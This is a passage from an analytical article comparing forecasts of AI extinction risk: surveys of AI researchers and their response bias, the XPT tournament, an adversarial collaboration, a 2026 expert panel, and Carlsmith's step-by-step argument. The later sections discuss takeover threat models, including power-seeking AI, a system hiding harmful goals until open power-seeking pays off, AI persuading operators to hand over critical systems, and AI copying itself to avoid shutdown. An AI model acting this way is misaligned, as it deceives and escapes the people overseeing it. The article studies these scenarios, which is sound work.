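| How many times as likely to reply | Share of the field giving 10% or more | Share of the field giving 5% or more |
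|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 40% | 58% |
| 1.5 | 31% | 48% |
| 2 | 25% | 41% |
| 3 | 18% | 32% |

Christiano thought it implausible that response rates to a survey about "progress in AI" would differ by a factor of three between worried and unworried people, and even a factor of two would have surprised him. The largest differences between groups, such as academia and industry, were a factor of about 1.5. He took that as a reasonable guide to how much response rates differed by opinion, and concluded that the true share giving 10% or more could be 30%, or 50% if worried people were less likely to reply.

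The median is more fragile than his example suggests. According to the formula, a factor of only 1.4 would bring the share who gave at least 5% below half, and so the median below 5%. The check on people who had thought little about the subject doesn't rule this out, because among them too, researchers with a vague unease about AI might be slightly more willing to spend 15 minutes answering questions about its future than researchers who find such surveys silly. But even with a factor of 1.4, nearly half of the field would give at least 5%.

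Some people don't respond because of their opinions. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they weren't taking part. Only 12 did, and two of them mentioned consequences they feared from such research, including campaigns to slow AI down. Grace thinks such opinions might account for at most 10% of non-respondents, which would have been 8.5% of everyone contacted in 2023. If all of those people would have answered below 5% and the other non-respondents resembled the respondents, the share answering at least 5% would fall from 58% to 53%, and the median would stay the same.

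Without assumptions about the people who didn't reply, the survey shows very little. Respondents who gave a probability of at least 5% made up about 9% of the people contacted in 2023. The share in the field would be 9% if no non-respondent agreed with them and 94% if all of them did. Neither extreme is plausible, but any estimate in between depends on judgements about who replies and why. One critic in the same discussion therefore refused to draw conclusions from a 15% response rate and pointed out that leading medical journals ask for at least 60%.

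Grace and colleagues answer that a 15% response rate is normal for such a large survey. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median response rate of 26%, but predicted only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. AI Impacts therefore did no worse than others, but a low response rate can still bias the results. The critic proposed inviting a smaller random sample of perhaps 4,000 people and paying them $100 each. Grace replied that when she tried paying $100, it had, if anything, lowered the response rate, which the critic found hard to believe. But in her later account of the survey's weaknesses, Grace suggests paying some respondents much more than $50 to measure the bias.

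The known differences in who responded don't all inflate the extinction estimates. Women were about two-thirds as likely to respond as the average person invited and expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of those invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also less likely to respond, and their median extinction estimates were higher, so a sample balanced by nationality might give a higher figure. Even if everyone responded, the results could still be skewed, because people who expect AI research to end in disaster are presumably less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about the field.

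In 2019 Baobao Zhang and her colleagues independently surveyed authors from NeurIPS and ICML, the two conferences that AI Impacts also used in 2016 and 2022. They contacted 2,652 people, and 524 took part. According to Grace and colleagues, the respondents' median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%, compared with 5% in both AI Impacts surveys. Researchers may have become less worried for a few years, but a different mix of respondents or a different questionnaire could also have lowered the figure.

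### Groups that selected themselves

In two surveys from 2026, concern about AI clearly influenced who took part. The first was of a Harvard audience that had come to hear Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talk about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer was in the band from 40% to 60%, and the mean was 50.5%. The second was of attendees at the Summit on Existential Security, 59 of whom agreed to the publication of their answers. Their median was 25% and their mean 34%, although their question had a deadline of 2100. It also covered extinction from every cause, so their estimates for AI alone may be lower.

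People like these can't make up much of the ESPAI sample, and leaving them out would hardly change the headline mean. If the 10.3% of respondents with a particular interest in the subject had answered like the summit attendees, whose mean was 34%, the mean for everyone else on the general question would be about 14%, compared with 16.2% for all respondents.

The Harvard poll also offers some evidence of how firmly people hold such opinions. After about an hour of talk, discussion and audience questions, the median had risen to the 60–80% band. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that 9 of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Two of the ten self-described experts lowered their estimates, and none raised them. Some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, and an audience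 at a book talk may be easier to persuade than a group of researchers. But many ESPAI respondents had also given the subject little thought, and an hour with a good speaker on either side might change their answers.

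## Why superforecasters gave much lower numbers

Many of the researchers who answered the ESPAI had hardly considered human extinction before they had to give a percentage. The Forecasting Research Institute designed the XPT so that people would think about it for longer. From June to October 2022, 169 participants wrote forecasts, defended them in teams and tried to persuade one another. *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes the hope that experts' knowledge and superforecasters' skill at prediction would lead the two groups to converge on good estimates, but they did not converge on AI.

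### Who took part and what they had to do

The participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute recruited the experts by writing to organisations that work on existential risk, university departments and company laboratories, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. Hundreds of people expressed interest, and two analysts independently assessed their publications and work history, with a third settling disagreements. Only 32 of the 80 experts specialised in AI. The others worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run dangers in general.

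This way of recruiting doesn't produce a sample of machine learning authors. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk. In the ESPAI, by contrast, about one respondent in ten had a particular interest in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines.

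Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI results with the institute, describes four stages, in which participants forecast individually and refined their numbers and reasons in teams. According to one participant, the tournament had already been running for months when superforecasters and experts began to exchange arguments. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked in time to award prizes, the institute rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say about dates after 2030, a method called reciprocal scoring. It also gave prizes for good written explanations.

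The superforecasters may have been a more mixed group than their name suggests. In the comments on Hadshar's post, a reader collected complaints from participants. One said they were not a superforecaster, although the organisers had apparently classed them as one. Another had seen people give an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. A few careless answers hardly affect the median of 88 forecasters, but evidently some participants did not think carefully about their forecasts.

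### The forecasts for AI

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would wipe out humanity or reduce the world population below 5,000. A separate question asked about an AI catastrophe, in which more than 10% of humanity dies within five years. Hadshar gives these medians:

| Outcome | Group | Answers | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
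| | AI experts | 29 | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 88 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts | 30 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

The relative gap was smaller for later dates and less severe outcomes. The experts' median probability of extinction by 2030 was 200 times the superforecasters'. The multiple fell to 37 for extinction by 2050 and 8 for extinction by 2100. For a catastrophe by 2100, it was less than 6. The exact multiples are uncertain because only about 30 AI experts answered.

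Published accounts of these figures sometimes differ, partly because the institute also asked about extinction from any cause, for which the medians were 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), even the institute's research director at one point gives 6% and 1% from memory as the medians for AI.

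The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from AI was 0.38%, higher than for any other danger in Hadshar's comparison. Their median for nuclear war was 0.074%, about a fifth as high. But they thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe, at 4% compared with 2.13%. The institute also asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the risks. Both groups gave the largest share to AI, even though their probabilities of extinction from AI differed eightfold.

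### How much of the gap comes from the questions

The ESPAI's hundred-year question is the closest match to the tournament's question about extinction by 2100, but the two still differ in several ways.

| | ESPAI, hundred-year question, 2023 | XPT, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 655 authors from six AI venues | 29 AI experts and 88 superforecasters |
| Outcome | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Extinction or fewer than 5,000 survivors |
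| Time limit | 100 years | 2100, then 78 years away |
| Incentive | $50 for taking part, nothing for accuracy | Rewards for predicting other participants' forecasts, prizes for good explanations |
| Effort | About 15 minutes for the whole survey | Up to five months, with team discussions |
| Median | 5% | 3% for AI experts, 0.38% for superforecasters |

The researchers' 5% is 13 times the superforecasters' 0.38%. The tournament's AI experts gave 3%, which roughly divides the gap into a factor of 1.7 (from 5% to 3%) and a factor of 8 (from 3% to 0.38%). If the researchers would have answered the tournament's question as its AI experts did, the broader outcome, the longer time limit and the shorter questionnaire would account for the factor of 1.7. The factor of 8 would be a real disagreement between people who had read the same question. If the researchers' figure is instead the 10% of December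 2024, the differences between the two studies would account for a factor of 3.3, and the factor of 8 would stay the same.

But the tournament's AI experts may have been more worried than typical machine learning authors. If typical authors had answered the tournament's question with 1%, the differences between the studies would account for a factor of 5, and the authors would have disagreed with the superforecasters by a factor of only 2.6. The available data can't show which division is right. This objection doesn't apply to the eightfold gap inside the tournament, since both groups answered the same question under the same rules. But that gap doesn't measure how far superforecasters are from machine learning researchers in general.

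The time limit may also matter more than the ESPAI results suggest. Researchers gave much the same answers with a deadline of a hundred years as without one, but superforecasters were more sensitive to the date. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour or transform the economy as profoundly, will exist by 2070. Hadshar compares their answers with the earlier forecasts of the same people:

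| Extinction probability | Superforecasters | AI experts | Experts' median as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through AI by 2100, no assumption | 0.225% | 2% | 9 |
| By 2100, if AGI exists by 2070 | 1% | 6% | 6 |
| By 2200, if AGI exists by 2070 | 3% | 7% | 2.3 |

When both groups assumed that AGI would arrive, the experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', so doubts about its arrival explain only a small part of the disagreement. Extending the deadline by a hundred years made a larger difference. It tripled the superforecasters' median and hardly raised the experts', which closed most of the gap. If the institute had given superforecasters the ESPAI's general question, which has no deadline, they might well have answered several percent. The gap narrowed at each step, but the exact multiples mean little because only about 23 AI experts took part in this follow-up and its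 questions about AGI didn't define extinction.

### What the two sides argued

Each team had to summarise its members' reasons, and Hadshar's selection from these summaries shows how much the strict definition of extinction mattered to people with low forecasts. One team's most common argument was that killing all but 5,000 people would be incredibly difficult, even for a superintelligent system with hostile aims. Another team noted that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people belong to groups that have no contact with the outside world. A third argued that an AI that attacked humanity would have as little reason to hunt down villagers in Papua New Guinea as to exterminate the world's raccoons, which pose little or no threat to it.

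This is a good argument against expecting deliberate extermination, but a weaker one against expecting extinction as a side effect. Participants with high forecasts imagined an AI system that lowers atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, or cools the planet so that its servers run better. Living somewhere remote would not protect anyone from either. The argument also doesn't apply to disempowerment. If machines made every important decision but left the villagers alone, an ESPAI respondent could count that as the disaster in the question, but an XPT forecaster could not. So the superforecasters would probably have given the ESPAI's broader outcome a higher probability, although the tournament didn't test this.

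The teams also disagreed about whether AI would become powerful enough by 2100. People with low forecasts pointed to decades of bold predictions that had failed, and to experts who think that AGI will need a scientific breakthrough whose timing nobody can predict. People with high forecasts replied that recent systems had improved faster than most experts had predicted. A forecaster can accept both observations and still not know how much weight to give each.

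They disagreed similarly about whether governments would give an AI authority over nuclear weapons. One side thought they never would, because faster decisions bring no benefit in a nuclear war and a misread sensor could be fatal. The other side thought that armed forces want to respond to a suspected attack as quickly as possible and would be tempted to let a machine help. Some expected regulation once the danger became visible, while others thought regulation was impossible. Nobody in 2022 could have looked up the answers, because these questions concern what people and machines will do in situations that have never occurred.

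### Why months of debate changed few minds

The Forecasting Research Institute found that even the most active participants rarely changed their minds, although they could earn money by persuading others. Some of the reasons were practical. A reader of the institute's announcement pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so many experts left before they could convince anyone. One participant usually had to wait more than a week for feedback and had forgotten the details by the time it arrived.

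Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster in the tournament, wrote that the persuasion phases lasted nearly three months but produced little new after a couple of weeks. The organisers asked participants to focus on at least 15 of the 59 questions, and ideally more. McCluskey would have preferred to concentrate on the central disagreements, such as how suddenly AI might go from human to superhuman ability.

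McCluskey expected AI to become very powerful this century, while many of his fellow superforecasters saw the recent progress as another round of hype. His main success in changing minds was with a man who thought it a great mystery how a machine could understand cause and effect. McCluskey pointed him to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for his mathematical theory of causation, and the man began to think the problem might be solvable. But the man probably had other doubts of the same kind that he never described. If a low forecast rests on a dozen such doubts, an opponent has to discover and answer most of them before the forecaster raises it much.

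Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, give a less flattering explanation. They write that the lack of movement would be puzzling if participants had methodically weighed the evidence, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, and do so more freely when no result will come soon enough to embarrass them. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI gave particularly extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. These participants also overestimated how high others' long-range forecasts of AI risk would be.

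The extreme long-range forecasts could also be sincere. Someone who believes that AI will be fairly harmless until it surpasses people, and very dangerous afterwards, would give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and extreme ones for 2100. The overestimates are harder to explain away, but they show that worried participants misjudged their colleagues, not necessarily AI. Superforecasters were just as unlikely to be embarrassed by their forecasts for 2100, which could also have let them stick to low numbers.

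The tournament's background material, which both groups had, listed seven earlier estimates of AI risk, four of which were exactly 5%. One reader suspected that this list had influenced the experts, whose median ended up not far below 5%. But the superforecasters gave 0.38%, so the list can explain the gap only if it affected the experts much more strongly.

A difference in general outlook may matter more. The institute found that people who gave high risk forecasts for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and biological threats. Some participants apparently think the world is fragile, while others think it can recover from almost anything, and an argument about the future of neural networks is unlikely to change either belief.

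At first, new evidence didn't change many minds either. In May 2023, two months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute asked a few participants whether they wanted to revise their forecasts. According to Astral Codex Ten, most did not.

### Eleven sceptics and eleven worried experts

If the debate had failed because people were tired, anonymous and busy with 59 questions, a smaller project on AI alone should have worked better. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes the project, in which eleven people concerned about AI and eleven sceptics worked together to find out why they disagreed. The concerned participants were all AI experts, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters.

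The main question was about an existential catastrophe by 2100, which covered human extinction and a collapse of the population or economy from which humanity would not recover. It left out a disaster that one reader of the results considered more likely, in which AI systems take over and the economy grows enormously, while some people survive but have no power. The institute therefore also asked about less extreme outcomes.

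| Median forecast | Concerned group | Sceptical group |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe through AI by 2100, at the start | 25% | 0.1% |
| Existential catastrophe through AI by 2100, at the end | 20% | 0.12% |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% |
| AI outperforms people in at least 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 88% | 90% |
| Wider range of severe harms from AI within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

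Each group moved toward the other by about a fifth of its original figure, which was five percentage points for the concerned group and 0.02 points for the sceptics. The concerned group's median was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end.

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the institute had considered four explanations for such disagreements: the two sides had not engaged properly with each other's arguments, they expected different things in the next few years, they expected different things in the more distant future, or they disagreed about the world in general, for instance about how well governments respond to new dangers. He thinks the project is evidence against the first explanation, because participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and understood their opponents well by the end. He concedes that a critic could always ask for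 more time, but he sees no sign that 1,000 hours would have brought agreement.

He was most disappointed that near-term expectations explained so little. Participants had searched for cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's mind. The best ones would resolve by 2030, so both sides could learn something within a few years. One was whether an independent body such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would conclude that a leading model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The sceptics said their estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1% if that happened.

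The sceptics gave only about a 1% chance to the event that would raise their estimate tenfold. A forecaster's current estimate should equal the average of their possible later estimates, weighted by how likely each is. A sceptic who now says 0.1%, and would say 1% if the event happened, should say about 0.09% if it didn't, because 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is roughly 0.1%. So this sceptic expected to give nearly the same estimate in 2030 almost regardless of what happened by then. Across both groups, participants expected even the best crux to close only about one percentage point of their 25-point gap.

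The two sides agreed much more about the long run. Both thought it very likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100, so the sceptics weren't assuming AI would stay weak, although the groups may have pictured systems of different strength. They also gave similar chances, 30% and 40%, to a set of outcomes over 1,000 years that included extinction caused by AI, as well as a halving of the population or a large fall in human wellbeing caused by misused or misaligned AI.

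Karger concludes that much of the disagreement is about when AI will become dangerous, and some arithmetic supports him. A constant yearly risk that added up to 30% over 1,000 years would give a probability of about 2.7% by 2100. The sceptics gave 0.12% to an existential catastrophe by then, so either they expect most of the danger in later centuries or their 30% mainly reflects milder outcomes. The institute extended the period and broadened the outcome in the same question, so the answers can't show which change raised the sceptics' number more. People asked about the next thousand years may also say 30% mainly because anything could happen in that time. If so, the agreement on 30% to 40% may reflect shared ignorance more than a shared view of AI.

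Rodriguez, who conducted the interview, took the result to mean that both groups would want many of the same precautions, though one would feel more urgency. One of the sceptics later wrote that their group broadly agreed that even a risk of 0.1% to 1% is frighteningly high. This fits how superforecasters in the XPT divided their imaginary $10,000. But timing matters to a government deciding whether to act now or wait. Someone who places most of the danger after 2100 can reasonably prefer to spend the next decade on research, while someone who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at 20% will want restrictions much sooner.

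The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well overall on the tournament's near-term questions, so comparing the groups' accuracy there does little to settle their disagreement.

### What a new panel said in 2026

The XPT forecasts date from before ChatGPT. For more recent numbers, the institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026 it asked about an AI catastrophe of the same size as in the XPT, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. This time participants had to answer separately for different speeds of AI progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it can match or surpass the best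 people at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians, shown here next to the earlier forecasts:

| AI catastrophe killing more than 10% of people | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| XPT superforecasters 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
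| XPT AI experts 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |

For 2050 and 2100, the 2026 experts gave estimates close to the superforecasters' 2022 estimates if AI progress is slow, and close to the AI experts' 2022 estimates if it is rapid. The follow-up to the XPT doesn't support explaining the 2022 disagreement by expected speed alone, because a sixfold gap remained when both groups assumed AGI by 2070. But the 2026 figures show that a single group's estimate can vary fivefold with an assumption about the next four years, which a headline giving only one percentage for AI catastrophe leaves out.

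The 2% and the 10% are conditional, so the experts' overall estimate also depends on how likely they think each scenario is. An expert who thought slow and rapid progress were equally likely, and the only possibilities, would arrive at 6%. The comparison with 2022 is also loose because the panel isn't the same group as the tournament's experts. And an event that kills a tenth of humanity is far from extinction. In the XPT, the AI experts' median probability for such a catastrophe by 2100 was four times their median for extinction, and the superforecasters' was nearly six times their own median for extinction.

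Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. Assuming slow progress, AI's share was about 30%. Individual experts differed partly because they classified risks differently. Some argued that AI is becoming so widespread that it would play a part in almost any future catastrophe, while others considered the risks without AI substantial too. For example, a war that begins after a faulty AI warning could be counted as either an AI or a non-AI catastrophe.

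The institute's published medians for a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity cover only the experts, so they don't show whether superforecasters still give much lower numbers. Superforecasters were more pessimistic than the experts about a smaller disaster. They gave a 70% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050, compared with 62% among the experts and 35% among the public. Some panel members thought that disasters of this size would lead governments to impose protective rules before anything could kill a tenth of humanity, while others did not expect the rules to come in time.

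## Whether past cases or theory can justify any number

The superforecasters and AI experts in the XPT argued for months, but neither group could produce a calculation that the other had to accept. Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' written reasons and found no quantitative models behind them, least of all for what would happen once powerful AI exists. Some participants imagined an AI that persuades its operators to hand over critical systems. Others thought an AI might look for resources in space and leave the Earth alone. Narayanan and Kapoor see nothing wrong with such speculation, but think it gives a forecaster's hunch no more authority than anyone else's.

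### The argument in premises

Their case against the numbers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Only similar past cases, a trusted model or trust in the forecaster's judgement can persuade a sceptic of a probability.
2. No past cases resemble AI extinction closely enough to count.
3. Nobody has a trustworthy model from which to derive its probability.
4. Judgement can't make up for this, because good judgement itself has to draw on past cases or a model.
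5. Therefore no forecaster can give a sceptic a good reason to accept any particular number.

The premise about judgement doesn't dismiss intuition. A dermatologist may recognise a dangerous mole at a glance without being able to say how. She still relies on past cases, because she has seen thousands of moles and learned which ones were cancer. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people often can't explain their intuitive reasoning. Their objection is that nobody has seen any AI extinctions or learned a tested theory of them, so a forecaster's intuition has nothing comparable to draw on. (A forecaster could also point to a record of accurate predictions, but that helps only if skill at ordinary questions carries over to this one.)

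Narayanan and Kapoor treat past cases and models as separate sources that must each be good enough alone, but a forecaster could combine weak evidence of both kinds. To reach their conclusion, they need the stronger claim that all the available cases and models together still leave the probability almost completely open.

### What past cases can tell us

Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from thousands of past accidents, but forecasters in 2015 had no earlier exits from the euro to consult when judging whether Greece would leave. Philip Tetlock, whom Narayanan and Kapoor quote, found several reference classes, or sets of comparable past events: failed negotiations, states that withdrew from international agreements, and forced currency conversions. Suppose, using invented figures, that 40% of comparable negotiations had failed and 10% of states in comparable disputes had withdrawn. A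 forecaster could start between 10% and 40% and adjust for what was special about Greece. Tetlock argues that even the Arab Spring and the collapse of the Soviet Union belong to such classes.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the use of reference classes for political events and treat uniqueness as a matter of degree. They therefore can't reject a number just because the event has never happened, since no country had ever left the euro either. They have to show that the reference classes proposed for AI extinction are much less informative. They discuss three: animal extinctions, past transformations such as the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people.

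Animal extinctions show that a more capable species can cause another to die out. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), a report written at the funder Open Philanthropy, considers a related argument about chimpanzees. Humans now control their fate, and many people attribute this to human intelligence. If chimpanzees had been able to choose, they should have been careful about creating humans, so perhaps humans should be careful about creating more intelligent machines. Carlsmith finds the argument suggestive but far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they never controlled the fate of mice. And unlike chimpanzees, which had no say in how humans evolved, people can shape the AI systems they build. Even if the analogy is sound, it doesn't provide a frequency, because only one species has ever gained this kind of power.

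The industrial revolution transformed almost every society, and humanity survived it. But we can't use one survival to distinguish a 1% risk from a 20% risk, because survival is the likely outcome either way. The history of technology is more useful for the narrower question of whether people can hold back a dangerous invention. Carlsmith mentions that the United States cut back on nuclear power after several accidents, that nuclear weapons have spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that people have refrained from cloning humans. An analyst could use such cases to estimate how governments react to frightening events, but not how hard it is to control a machine more capable than its makers.

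Past accidents are evidence of how often complex technology fails and how much harm the failures do. The Chernobyl disaster cost about $770 billion in 2021 dollars, by a figure Carlsmith cites. But he points out that radioactive contamination isn't trying to spread or to resist cleanup. An AI system that seeks power would work against anyone who tried to stop it, so a record of accidents that people eventually contained may be a poor guide to the risk from AI.

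Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that we can learn nothing from these classes about the main uncertainties, which are whether people will develop superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it. They are right that the classes can't justify a percentage, but the general claim is too strong. They also acknowledge that past breakthroughs and catastrophes offer qualitative insights.

In a post that Narayanan and Kapoor cite (*In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*), the blogger Scott Alexander suggests a broader class, technologies in general. Most technologies don't destroy the world, so he thinks a forecaster should start with a low probability. But he adds that AI is more likely to destroy the world than a new way of cracking walnuts, so forecasters shouldn't treat it as a typical technology.

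A formula by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much depends on that qualification. If an event has happened in none of *n* past cases, the formula gives it a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the next. If the class is 20 technologies that reshaped society, the chance that the next one ends humanity is 1/22, or about 4.5%, which is close to the researchers' 5% in 2023. With a class of 1,000 major inventions, the chance falls to about 0.1%, which is below the superforecasters' 0.38%. With a million patented devices, it is about one in a million. No technology has ended humanity so far, so the estimates differ only because of which technologies the analyst counts as similar to AI, and the number of past cases can't determine that choice. The count of extinctions would also be zero however dangerous technology had been, because nobody would be left to record one.

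### Why AI has no equivalent of the asteroid calculation

A good model can produce a probability without similar past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a Sherlock Holmes story in which a thief is looking for a jewel hidden in one of six busts of Napoleon. If Holmes has no reason to favour any bust, he can work out without burglary statistics that the chance of the jewel being in one of two particular busts is a third.

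Scientists estimate the risk from asteroids by combining observations with a model. They have recorded thousands of small impacts, so they can work out how quickly impacts become rarer as their energy increases. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an impact with one unit of energy happens once a year and that each tenfold increase in energy makes impacts ten times rarer. An impact of a million units then happens about once in a million years, even though nobody has observed one. To work out how large an impact would cause a global catastrophe, scientists use physics and data from nuclear weapons tests to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. If the answer is a million units, the chance of such an impact in the next century is about 1 in 10,000.

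The frequency of large asteroid impacts can be estimated from that of small ones because both come from the same physical process. Small and large AI failures may not be related in this way. Carlsmith expects people to respond to early failures, such as AI systems stealing money or seizing control of infrastructure. Companies might recall products and governments might pass laws, so small disasters could make a large one less likely, which is not true of asteroid impacts. Carlsmith also warns that a system with harmful long-term goals might behave well for years because seeking power openly isn't yet worth the risk. In that case, even a long period without incidents would be little reassurance. An analyst with a complete list of AI incidents would still not know how to estimate the probability of extinction from it.

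A reader who commented on the essay pointed out another difference, which is that it is unclear what "no precautions" would mean for AI. Scientists can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, and then ask how much a deflection programme would reduce it. Climate scientists can also describe a world without climate policy, because a company that ignores the climate has no incentive to cut its own emissions. But AI companies work on controlling their systems anyway, since customers want products that do what they are told. Two forecasters who both say 5% may therefore have assumed very different amounts of safety work.

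Researchers have modelled parts of the problem. Some forecasts of when AI will match human abilities start from an estimate of how many computations the human brain performs and assume an AI system would need about as many. Narayanan and Kapoor consider these assumptions much shakier than assumptions about asteroids. These models also leave out whether people would lose control of the system.

Some theorists have tried to prove mathematically that AI systems with a wide variety of goals would have reason to seek power. Thorstad, in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, raises five challenges to these theorems and applies them to two models, one by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares and the other by Alexander Turner and colleagues. Even with a theorem that met all five challenges, a forecaster would still have to know which goals engineers will give their systems, how many faults testers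 will catch and how governments will respond.

Any model may be wrong, too. Narayanan and Kapoor quote the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who argues that this possibility often matters more than the model's result when the probability is low. Suppose a model puts a risk at 0.001%, but there is a 5% chance that the model is badly mistaken, in which case the risk is 1%. The overall risk is then about 0.05%, roughly fifty times the model's figure, and nearly all of it comes from guesses about the model's errors. Narayanan and Kapoor infer that forecasters who follow Bostrom's advice can only offer guesses. Strictly, the asteroid estimate depends on such a guess as well, but it is better because physicists have tested the physics so thoroughly that a gross error is unlikely.

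### Breaking the risk into steps

Carlsmith tried to replace one large guess with six smaller ones by estimating the chance of each step toward an existential catastrophe by 2070, assuming that the earlier steps had happened. He considered AI agents that make and carry out plans, understand how gaining power over people would help them, and outperform the best people at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. The forecasting firm Good Judgment later asked superforecasters to estimate the same probabilities, and Carlsmith published the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

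| Step, if all earlier ones happen | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Such agents become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some agents seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
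| This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six steps multiplied | 5% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters' answers imply a 42% chance that the first three steps all happen, twice Carlsmith's 21%. But they thought it much less likely that AI agents would cause a trillion dollars of damage, and that such damage would lead to a permanent loss of human power. Those two answers alone would make their result about 21 times lower than his. Their answer on the last step lowers it further, though Carlsmith regards that step as largely a question of ethics. Without it, his result would be 5.4% and theirs 0.5%.

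A sceptic can learn more from Carlsmith's separate numbers for each step than from a bare "5%". Someone who thinks governments would step in after the first expensive failure knows which number to dispute, and can look for evidence about how governments have behaved. But no past cases or tested theory determine what the numbers should be. Carlsmith himself calls them subjective and unstable, thinks his steps are too vague for a proper forecast, and mainly wants to help people disagree productively. He also admits that most of the people he discusses these questions with are already worried about AI. By May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

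Multiplication makes results like these very sensitive to small differences in opinion. If one analyst gives each of six steps a 50% chance, the product is about 1.6%. If a colleague gives each step 74%, the product is about 16%. Neither would think the other unreasonable at any single step, but their final estimates differ by a factor of ten. Carlsmith saw the same effect when he tried low and high values for his own steps, with results ranging from about 1% to about 40%. Even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10%, depending on his mood and on which considerations he had in mind.

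The number of steps can also affect the result. Many people hesitate to say 99%, even about something nearly certain, so adding steps tends to lower the product. Four extra steps at 90% each reduce it by about a third. People may also find it hard to imagine that all the earlier steps have happened. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage, for instance, attempts to control it would clearly have gone badly, so a further loss of control should seem more likely than it does today. Carlsmith tried to check for such biases by rewriting his argument twice, once with only three steps and once as a list of ways things could go well. He got about 5% both times, but the test is weak because he was already used to his original numbers.

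The superforecasters' answers suggest that this problem is real. When they estimated the overall probability directly, they gave 1%, five times the 0.2% obtained by multiplying their answers for the six steps. Individual forecasters may still have been consistent, because the product of the median answers isn't necessarily the median of the individual products. But a journalist could have reported either figure as the group's view.

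Other critics reject the chain's structure. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Nate Soares agrees that the risk is at least 5%, but thinks that number is "much too low". His own estimates for a chain of three steps were 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to about 77%. According to the entry *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a catastrophe in Carlsmith's model requires all six conditions, whereas in Soares's any one of several is enough. If humanity's survival depends on six things going right, and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is only 26%. People's reluctance to give extreme percentages therefore lowers the estimated risk when a catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, but raises it when survival requires many things to go right. *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* similarly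 argues that Carlsmith should ask how the world could reach a state in which a catastrophe is extremely unlikely, rather than how one might happen.

### How one set of answers produced four estimates

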